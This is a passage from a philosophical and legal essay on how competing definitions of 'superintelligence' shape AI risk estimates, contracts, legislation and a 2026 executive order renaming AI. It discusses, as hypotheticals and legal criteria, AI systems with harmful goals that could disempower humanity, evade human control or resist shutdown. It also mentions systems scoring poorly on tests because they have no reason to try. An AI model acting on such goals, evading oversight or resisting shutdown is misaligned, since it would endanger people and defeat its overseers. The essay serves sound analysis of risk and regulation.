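B faces the hidden question again when somebody asks how likely the engineers are to build a superintelligence at all. B has to answer 30%, and add that the other 70% of the time they will build something just as powerful and very harmful. To reach these figures, B needs to know what A needed to know, namely how many of the systems have harmful goals. A would describe the engineers' task as making their superintelligence safe, and B would describe it as making sure that what they build is a superintelligence, but the work is the same.

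### Changing the number by changing the facts

Unlike a change of definition, a discovery could lower the risk. For example, Häggström could not rule out that there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would obey. If the assessors think there is a 20% chance that such truths exist and forbid harming people, the probability that the engineers will build a harmful system falls from 70% to 0.8 × 70% = 56%. A and B should both accept the new figure, because it reflects a change in what they expect the machines to do.

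Häggström reasons similarly. He thinks the possibility of such truths lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but not to zero. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

In a 2014 book, Bostrom also considered a case that challenges B's 0% estimate, in which the correct morality is simply to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligent machine that acted on this morality would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so the machine would kill us. It would have good goals by the correct standard and would count as superintelligent in B's strong sense. B can therefore promise that no superintelligence would harm us only by assuming that good goals are also safe for human beings.

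The hidden question can return, as it does in a published argument about AI risk. Müller and Cannon charge that the standard argument for existential risk equivocates between two senses of "intelligence". Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon reject the argument but add that "highly capable instrumental AI" could still cause significant damage if people design or use it badly. They allow that this may be a catastrophic risk but say that such an AI would not be a general superintelligence, a distinction that would do little to reassure somebody worried about the 70 harmful systems.

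But Müller and Cannon do more than relabel the danger. They point out that programs already play Go far better than any human but have no information about the world outside the game. To threaten humanity, such a program would have to consider the wider situation, and they doubt that it could do this without also being able to reflect on its goals. If they are right, and if reflection improves goals, fewer than 70 of the 100 systems could exist. This is a good reason to revise the number, and it doesn't depend on how they use the word "intelligence".

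### What the goal-neutral sense can hide

B can make a similar complaint about A. If people tend to listen to whatever they call intelligent, calling all 100 systems "superintelligent" may persuade them to take advice from the 70 harmful ones. Someone who followed the rule "do what the superintelligence recommends" would be safe under B's definition but in great danger under A's.

But with B's definition, the rule is safe only for people who can tell the 30 good systems from the 70 harmful ones, and those people could avoid the harmful systems under any name. For everyone else, B's definition may make things worse, because anyone who wrongly calls a harmful system "superintelligent" in B's sense also vouches for its goals. Careful readers who use A's definition can at least see that they still have to ask about the goals.

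A recent experiment suggests that the words used for a machine may have little immediate effect on how much people defer to it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans several pages to read about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read versions that described the systems in human terms, while others read the same content without this language. For example, one version called recommendation systems "smart engines" and the other called them "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, including whether they would prefer an AI to a human doctor.

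The final analysis included 815 people. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, they favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the preference for an AI doctor, and were inconclusive on the other. A separate group who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI came to see AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. So one session of reading could change people's minds, but the articles' content mattered much more than whether they described AI in human terms.

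This is some evidence against B's worry, but not a direct test. Even the versions without human language referred to "AI", and no participant had to decide whether to follow a machine's advice. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated exposure over a long time might have an effect that would not show up in a single session.

B also worries that A assumes we can measure competence and goals separately. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for this kind of reason. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, so that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, nobody could freely pair a single level of competence with 100 different goals, as the example does.

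Even if a machine's intelligence is always tied to its values, those values might be terrible. The argument is more troubling for people who test machines. Suppose that half of the 70 harmful systems do badly in tests because, like the paperclip machine on Legg and Hutter's measure, they have no reason to try, while all 30 good ones do their best. The testers will then find 65 highly competent systems, of which 35 are harmful, and report that 54% of superintelligences are harmful. The real figure, in the goal-neutral sense, is 70%. Anyone who assumes that competence tests work equally well regardless of a machine's goals is likely to make this error, though the goal-neutral definition does not cause it.

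### Realists and pluralists about intelligence

Some philosophers and computer scientists think concepts of intelligence affect risk assessments much more deeply than this. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers hold two conceptions of intelligence, often without saying so. They argue that these conceptions lead researchers to interpret the same evidence differently and to fear different risks.

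An intelligence realist, in their terminology, believes that intelligence is a single universal capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that we can meaningfully compare very different systems by how well they approximate it. A pluralist denies all three claims and thinks that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed, and that no common scale can rank them.

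Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate the difference with desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which directions. This works very well in a desert with no landmarks but would work badly in a forest. A realist can say that ants and humans have found different approximate solutions to the same problem of planning a route under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the scientist who compares them.

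Researchers rarely say which view they hold, so the paper includes a table for inferring it from what they do and say. The version below simplifies the wording. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, and scaling laws describe how models improve as their size and training data increase.

| | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of intelligence | One capacity | Diverse, with common principles | Many capacities with no common scale |
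| Benchmarks | Combine scores from different domains | Separate scores plus an overall ranking | Separate scores only |
| Comparisons | "X is more intelligent than Y" | "X is more intelligent at this task" | Reject comparisons between different systems |
| Scaling laws | Progress towards AGI | Progress with gaps | Better results on particular benchmarks |
| Failures | Engineering problems | Some fixable, some fundamental | Fundamental mismatches |
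| Main risks | AGI | Existential and near-term risks | Near-term risks in particular settings |
| Preferred design | One general model | Separate modules | Specialised models |
| Success | Competence in every domain | Skill at a task, with some transfer | Explaining particular abilities |

Their main example of people reading the same evidence differently is a pair of papers. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues described the language model GPT-4 as an early, incomplete form of AGI because it did well in so many fields. They treated its weaknesses as missing components that engineers could add. Melanie Mitchell argued in 2021 that researchers keep mistaking success at narrow tasks for a first step towards general intelligence. She quoted an engineer's remark that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

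These papers differ greatly in outlook, but they cannot be rival readings of the same results, since Mitchell wrote hers two years before GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and later models have overcome many of its weaknesses. If a critic changes their mind when newer models overcome such weaknesses, the disagreement was at least partly about what larger models would be able to do.

Some abilities of AI models are called "emergent" because they seem to appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Some researchers took these jumps as a sign of real leaps in reasoning, while others replied that the jumps may come from the way the tests are scored. Suppose a five-digit answer earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 3% of the answers right, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time will get about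 59%, so a steady improvement in digit accuracy can look like a leap. Both sides are looking at the same data, and they could test this explanation by giving credit for each digit, without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

Oldenburg and colleagues say a pluralist would still ask whether a language model that produces correct sums is doing arithmetic in the same sense as a person. More data may not settle that question, so it is a more plausible example of a disagreement about concepts.

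The paper argues that realists worry about a single system that surpasses humans and pursues its goals in every domain. Pluralists worry more about harms that specialised systems already cause in particular settings, such as algorithmic bias in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. The paper acknowledges that many researchers worry about both.

This division differs from the one between A and B. The realists' model definition is Legg and Hutter's, which is neutral about goals, but a pluralist can be just as neutral. An ant's way of finding its nest is no less impressive to a pluralist if the ant is returning from a raid on another colony. B could also be a realist who thinks that there is a single scale of intelligence and that good goals raise an agent's position on it.

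A pluralist could also refuse to rank the 100 systems by intelligence and still agree that 70 of them are dangerous. Oldenburg and colleagues admit that if every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes much. They suggest that pluralists look instead at other properties, including how dangerous a system is to other agents.

Another problem is that the table uses people's views about risk to identify their conception of intelligence. If we classify somebody as a realist partly because they fear AGI, we cannot then cite that fear as evidence of what realism leads to. People's views about risk could also shape their conception of intelligence. A researcher who has spent years studying biased algorithms may find pluralism attractive because it fits their sense of what matters.

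The paper is a conceptual analysis of what researchers have written, with no survey or experiment of its own. It makes a plausible case that certain views tend to go together, but does not show that people's conception of intelligence causes them to fear one risk more than another.

### How to find out whether definitions make a difference

An experiment could test this. Researchers would describe the 100 systems to three randomly chosen groups of people. The first group would read A's definition of "superintelligent", the second would read B's, and the third would read about "type K systems", with no familiar word. Everybody would then estimate how likely the engineers are to build a harmful system, and say how much they would spend to prevent it.

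All three groups should give the same estimate, since they have the same facts. If people who read B's definition gave a lower estimate, the definition would have led them to underestimate the risk. If the groups agreed about the danger but wanted to spend different amounts, the word would be affecting their decisions in some other way, perhaps through its prestige or the alarm it causes. If neither the estimates nor the amounts differed, the choice of definition would matter much less for risk assessment than A and B suppose, at least when people have the facts.

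Real assessors rarely know the facts, so it would also be useful to survey experts, asking separately what they mean by "intelligence", what they expect machines to do and which risks they would put first. If experts with the same expectations but different definitions had different priorities, that would suggest the definition matters. Surveying the same people again over several years would help show whether the definition or the priorities came first.

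Recent studies provide only indirect evidence of how a change of definition affects a risk assessment, partly because researchers usually try to keep definitions constant. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people for a project on how the public thinks about AI. The survey helped researchers choose one definition to use throughout their later experiments. This is sensible if the aim is to study something else, but those experiments cannot show how a different definition would have affected the results.

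In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave 111 AI experts the same definition of AGI: AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Sharing a definition did not make them agree about risk. About 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and the answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other treating it as an uncontrollable agent.

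Field concludes that some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what AI is. But one of the statements that separated the clusters of respondents was that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", which is a prediction about machines, not a definition. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and they may not be typical. Field also notes that in other surveys, experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how the survey defines it, as we would expect, since changing the definition changes the event being forecast.

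*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) comes closest to a direct measurement. The researchers used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI's risks. The models broke each guest's argument into premises, compared optimists with pessimists, and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two people settled their other differences.

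Only 4% of the root disagreements about existential risk were about definitions. About 40% were about causes and effects, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make the failures of bad ones recoverable. In the debate about AI companions, about 10% of root disagreements were about definitions, because people disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship, but that sample was much smaller.

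The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. According to Koçak and colleagues, months of discussion produced little agreement, and the remaining disagreements again came mainly from different forecasts and ideas about cause and effect.

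These findings make it unlikely that most disagreement about existential risk is about the meaning of a word. But 4% may be too low, because people often do not define their terms. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, and the language models had to infer them. Suppose one guest says that a superintelligence would probably destroy us, and another says that it would not but does not mention that they would never call a destructive machine superintelligent. An analyst could easily record this as a disagreement about the future, although both guests expect the same 70 harmful systems.

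## Definitions of intelligence in funding, contracts and law

A contract or statute usually has to define its main terms, and a court can then make people act on those definitions. Companies and legislators have written several definitions relating to machine intelligence in recent years, but none depends on whether a machine's final goals are good. They focus on the words "artificial", "general" and "super", so they are relevant to the dispute between A and B only by analogy.

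### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when a system met this definition, and Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover that system.

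This gave OpenAI a reason to want a low standard for "AGI" and Microsoft a reason to want a high one. Suppose a company owes its partner 20% of its revenue until it reaches AGI, and its revenue is $30 billion a year. Even if the two agree about everything the newest model can do, $6 billion a year depends on whether they call it AGI. The charter's wording leaves room for argument. For example, it is unclear whether a system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work if it can do 60% of all jobs, but those jobs pay only 40% of all wages. LeCun, who denies that general intelligence exists, might have argued that no system could end the payments.

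In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This standard is much more exact than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it is far from what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence. A company could make that much from a popular program that did only one job, while a company whose machine could do everything might make almost nothing if competitors had built one too and prices had collapsed.

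In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. But OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue only until the panel verified AGI, so a great deal of money would still have depended on the panel's decision.

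Since a further amendment in April 2026, most of that money no longer depends on a declaration of AGI, which would previously have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The payments now run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

The companies had in effect used Chalmers's method of elimination. They wanted money and access to technology, and they could specify both in dates and dollars without using the word "AGI". The definition of AGI had mattered a great deal for several years, but it came to matter much less, although nobody had settled what general intelligence is.

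A contract could give a dispute about goals the same practical consequences. Suppose a donor promises a billion dollars to the first company to build a "superintelligence", and the contract uses the word in B's stronger sense. A panel would then have to decide whether the machine's final goals were reasonable, and the company would have a strong financial incentive to dispute a finding that they weren't.

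### Objectives in legal definitions of AI

Legal definitions of AI mention goals, but not whether the goals are good. The US Code, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". California's law on developers of the most advanced models, also reproduced there, covers systems that work out how to produce their outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", and the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase.

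The difference comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of AI many governments have borrowed. The 2019 version included the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD replaced in 2023, partly because during training a system can learn objectives that nobody wrote down. The federal definition still has the older wording.

The federal definition would probably cover the paperclip machine even if nobody gave it the goal of making paperclips. The definition covers any system that *can* make decisions for human-defined objectives, and a machine that can outplan a government can surely do that, whatever goal it pursues. The Californian definition doesn't raise this question because it doesn't require the objectives to be human-defined.

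These definitions otherwise apply regardless of a system's goal, so a program that helps a burglar choose houses is as much AI as one that finds tumours. They also set a very low standard of ability, since a spam filter makes predictions too. Calling a spam filter "AI" in a legal document is not praise, and the term implies much less there than it does in conversation.

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on what a system technically does, while the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thought and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues warned that definitions based on human comparison fit hypothetical machines better than those already in use, so regulators who relied on them might neglect existing harms. The three laws above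 avoid this problem. Recent bills on superintelligence do compare machines with people, but they are mainly about machines more capable than simple tools such as spam filters.

### What a ban on superintelligence would cover

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two conditions. The first is that it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

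An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence more strictly. The bill, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the government evaluate advanced AI systems. In the text that Congress published, a superintelligence must have *all* the listed characteristics. One is the ability to operate autonomously for long stretches "in pursuit of broad objectives". LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises the others as matching or exceeding human cognition across most domains and potentially modifying itself to get around human control.

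A British bill would restrict the development of AI systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise, evade or subvert the human authorities responsible for it. This criterion does not compare the systems with people. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill and that ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it.

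Two imaginary systems show how much the choice of definition matters. One does most office work as well as a person but needs checking every few minutes. The other can only break into computers, but does it well enough to shut down a government.

| | Supervised office worker | Government-stopping hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence | Probably superintelligence |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Not superintelligence | Not superintelligence |
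| Sobel | Probably not | Superintelligence |

People usually reserve "superintelligence" for minds far beyond ours, but a system can meet the first condition in Sanders and Casar's bill just by matching us. If the *Nature* commentary is right that AI is already generally intelligent, the ban could apply to models that companies are selling now. Under the bill, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, and people who evaded the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A defendant could argue, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues do, that good test results do not establish general competence.

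None of the three bills defines superintelligence as requiring good goals, and a legislator would have good reason to leave that requirement out. Suppose the government bans "superintelligence" in B's stronger sense, and engineers are about to build one of the 100 systems from the risk assessment. The law would forbid the 30 with good goals and permit the 70 that would do terrible harm. Under A's definition, it would forbid all 100. B would presumably tell the legislators to ban "very capable systems" instead. That would give them what they need, but B would be conceding that the law works better with A's concept.

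The British definition is nearly the reverse of B's, since every superintelligence in Sobel's sense can do serious damage, whatever its goals. ControlAI has also backed a British amendment with a similar definition, under which a superintelligence can escape human oversight and endanger national security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that this could become the first definition of superintelligence in law. When a supporter of these proposals says that "superintelligence is dangerous", they may be stating part of their definition as well as making a forecast.

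These definitions have had no legal force so far. S. 2938 went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and private members' bills like Sobel's very rarely become law.

### Should the law use the word at all?

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues that legislators should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to decide what a regulation covers. He says a legal definition should cover the cases that need regulating and no others, and should be precise, easy to understand, practical to apply and flexible enough to remain usable as the technology changes. He argues that existing definitions of AI fail the most important of these requirements.

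Schuett proposes that legislators start with the risks they want to reduce and then define what causes them. The cause may be a technical method, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), an application, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as the ability to physically act on the world. Suppose a city wants to stop shops from identifying people who walk past. A law restricting "AI" would also cover the shops' spam filters, and a camera company could argue that its product is only statistics. The city could avoid both problems by restricting facial recognition instead, because nobody would have to decide whether the camera is intelligent.

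Regulating specific risks requires legislators to know what the risks are. A law that lists facial recognition and self-driving cars won't cover a danger that appears the year after, while a law about "AI" might already cover it. To deal with this, the AI Act and the Californian law keep a broad definition of AI but attach most duties to something narrower, so meeting the definition has little legal effect by itself. California, for example, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by its size, which must be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

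Another solution is to measure the computation used to train a system. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, S. 2938 defines an "advanced" AI system as one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, though the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition for Congress to approve. A company can check this number without a theory of intelligence. But a system that took 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls outside the definition even if better engineering makes it more capable than one that took twice as many. Such a threshold is precise, as Schuett wants, but may no longer reflect the risk as methods improve.

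Schuett's argument concerns the term "artificial intelligence", but it seems at least as strong against a definition of intelligence that requires worthwhile goals. If courts would struggle to decide whether a program is intelligent, they would hardly find it easier to decide whether its goals are worthwhile. A risk-based law can still take goals into account by addressing how a system tends to behave. For instance, an inspector could test whether a system resists being shut down without deciding whether it is wise.

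### How far a law can stipulate its own meaning

A statute can define "vehicle" to include boats for its own purposes. Legislators can likewise stipulate a meaning for "intelligence", much as Bostrom did for his own argument. So even if B persuaded every newspaper in the country to use the word in the goal-laden sense, laws that define AI by function would still apply to the same machines.

Ordinary meaning can still affect how a court reads a definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. Prosecutors charged her under a law against chemical weapons, which it defined so broadly that they seemed to include almost any harmful chemical. The Supreme Court decided that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe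 what she did as using a chemical weapon.

A court might reason similarly about Sanders and Casar's bill. If prosecutors charged a company over a program that matched ordinary office workers, the company's lawyers could point out that no ordinary speaker calls such a program superintelligent. The everyday meaning would then help decide the case despite the bill's definition. This is most likely when a definition is vague or much broader than the word's normal meaning. The argument would be harder to use against a threshold such as 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

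How people ordinarily use the word "intelligence" may also matter before a bill becomes law. Voters and many legislators see the bill's title and perhaps a headline, but seldom read its definitions. Finding out whether the title changes how they vote would require studying their behavior as well as the bill's text.

### Do people judge a system by its name?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, varied the name for systems that make or support decisions about people in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants. The name affected how people perceived a system's properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it in use, including how much they trusted it. They conclude that companies could choose their terms strategically. They also warn that two experiments on the "same" technology may get different results because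 one called it an algorithm and the other AI.

In *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology in product and service descriptions on purchase intentions*, Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed people descriptions of products such as televisions that were identical except that some mentioned artificial intelligence. People who saw the term were less willing to buy, especially when the product was risky or expensive, and the difference seemed to come from lower emotional trust. So the word "intelligence" does not always lend a product prestige, and adding it may lose a company customers.

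These results appear to conflict with those of Hou and colleagues, who found little or no effect from describing AI in human terms. But they varied only the language around the term "AI", while Langer and colleagues changed the name of the system itself.

These effects may also come partly from the words' meanings, in which case they are not purely lexical. Someone who reads that a television contains AI has learned something about it, and may reasonably wonder whether it records conversations. "Computer program" and "artificial intelligence" also differ slightly in meaning, so people may have imagined different systems. To isolate the effect of the word, an experimenter would have to give people the same detailed description and change only the label.

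The results make it plausible that calling a machine "intelligent" affects how far people trust it, which is what B fears. They do not show that people assume an "intelligent" machine has good goals. For example, nobody in these studies had to choose between a capable machine with bad goals and a less capable one with good goals.

### Does the word bring in money?

Many people say that "AI" and "AGI" attract investment. The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues sent to the Rockefeller Foundation, asking it to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. McCarthy later said he chose the phrase partly to avoid an association with cybernetics, a neighbouring field. His explanation doesn't establish whether the foundation would have given less money if the proposal had used an existing name.

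The best evidence that a name can raise money comes from another technology, the internet. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), the economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-related names during the boom of the late 1990s. In the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose by about 74% more than the researchers would have expected without the name change. The rise did not depend on how much of a company's business was on the internet, so investors were apparently responding to the name, at least in the middle of a boom.

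The investment firm MMC Ventures reported in *The State of AI* (2019) that AI start-ups raised between 15% and 50% more in a funding round than other software companies. It also examined 2,830 European companies classed as AI start-ups and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to what they sold. These figures suggest that the AI label may help companies raise money, but they do not separate its effect from that of the technology. Start-ups that really use AI may raise more because it is expensive or because investors expect it to be profitable. In addition, third-party websites had often applied the label without asking the companies.

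Regulators treat at least some uses of the label "AI" as capable of misleading investors. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 in total over false claims about their use of AI. The claims were about what the firms' software did, so the cases would have been much the same if the firms had lied about using another technology. The cases do not show that clients would have reacted to the word "intelligence" alone.

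A definition can also affect funding by determining who qualifies for it. Federal research programmes rely on statutory definitions of AI. If Congress narrowed one of these definitions to include only the most capable systems, a scientist who builds a small model to detect crop disease might no longer qualify for a grant. This effect would come from the text of the law rather than the prestige of the word.

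There is no comparable evidence about A's concept or B's. An investor who cares only about returns might well prefer A's, since a machine can be profitable without having admirable goals. A charity that funds AI safety research might prefer B's, or might decide that the word "safe" already describes what it wants.

### An order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Donald Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. The order imposes a word on officials, instead of leaving speakers to negotiate over it, by directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows.

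The order's definition of Super Intelligence covers the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in the US Code (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The term therefore includes systems that do not surpass people, such as spam filters.

The order's stated purpose is to reflect "the transformative capabilities of these technologies" and the opportunities they create for Americans. The old name wrongly implies that the tools only copy human thinking, according to the official fact sheet cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first received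 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which instead described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

In December Trump said of the technology, "It's not artificial, it's super." He was objecting to a word, as a speaker does in saying "He's not happy; he's ecstatic!", and presumably not denying that people build these machines. He also called the new term "much more accurate". That claim is hard to defend for a spam filter, but easier for a system that can do things no person can.

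The order resembles the RAND expert's advice to say "keyboarding", since it gives a new name to something people already talk about. But "superintelligence" already meant an intellect beyond the human level, and it inspired awe and fear. The order gives the word the modest legal meaning of "AI" while keeping its impressive sound, so it fits Stevenson's account of persuasive definition quite well. A government that wants to promote the technology may welcome the awe, but the word also keeps its association with fear, and Sanders and Casar want to ban something with almost the same name.

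The executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" has little direct legal effect. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies federal law covers. Existing regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are. However, the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and possible changes to the definition of AI. If Congress adopted a new definition, that could change which research programmes and standards apply to a system.

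Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, points out that organisations that deal with the government may see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies still say "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in some of these settings but not in others. For instance, a supplier that promises its product "contains no SI" should find out which meaning the customer has in mind.

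California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded with an order under which state agencies will keep saying "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached or nearly reached superintelligence. Lieu and Trump could agree about what existing systems can do, but Lieu wants to reserve the term for a concept that Trump's order makes harder to express.

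In *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (2026), the linguist Tony Thorne asks whether names for technology should depend on "consensus or decree". The first two months suggest that a decree can change official usage fairly quickly, but not completely. Giella found that officials had mostly complied, though Trump had called people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". On its page about one initiative, the State Department describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced research awards for "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names.

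These are effects on vocabulary. The Energy Department's awards show that the government now spends money under the new name, but they don't show that it spends more because of it. Measuring the name's effect on budgets or attitudes would require estimating what they would have been under the old name, which is difficult because the order applies to every agency at once. California offers a partial comparison because its state agencies kept the old term, but Californians also read federal websites and watch the same news.

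The order is about "super" and "artificial", but a government could treat "intelligence" the same way. Suppose a later president agreed with B and ordered agencies to call a system "intelligent" only if it had good final goals. The statutes would still apply to the paperclip machine, because they define AI without mentioning good goals. But if the agencies complied, an official who searched their new reports for dangerous intelligent systems would find nothing.
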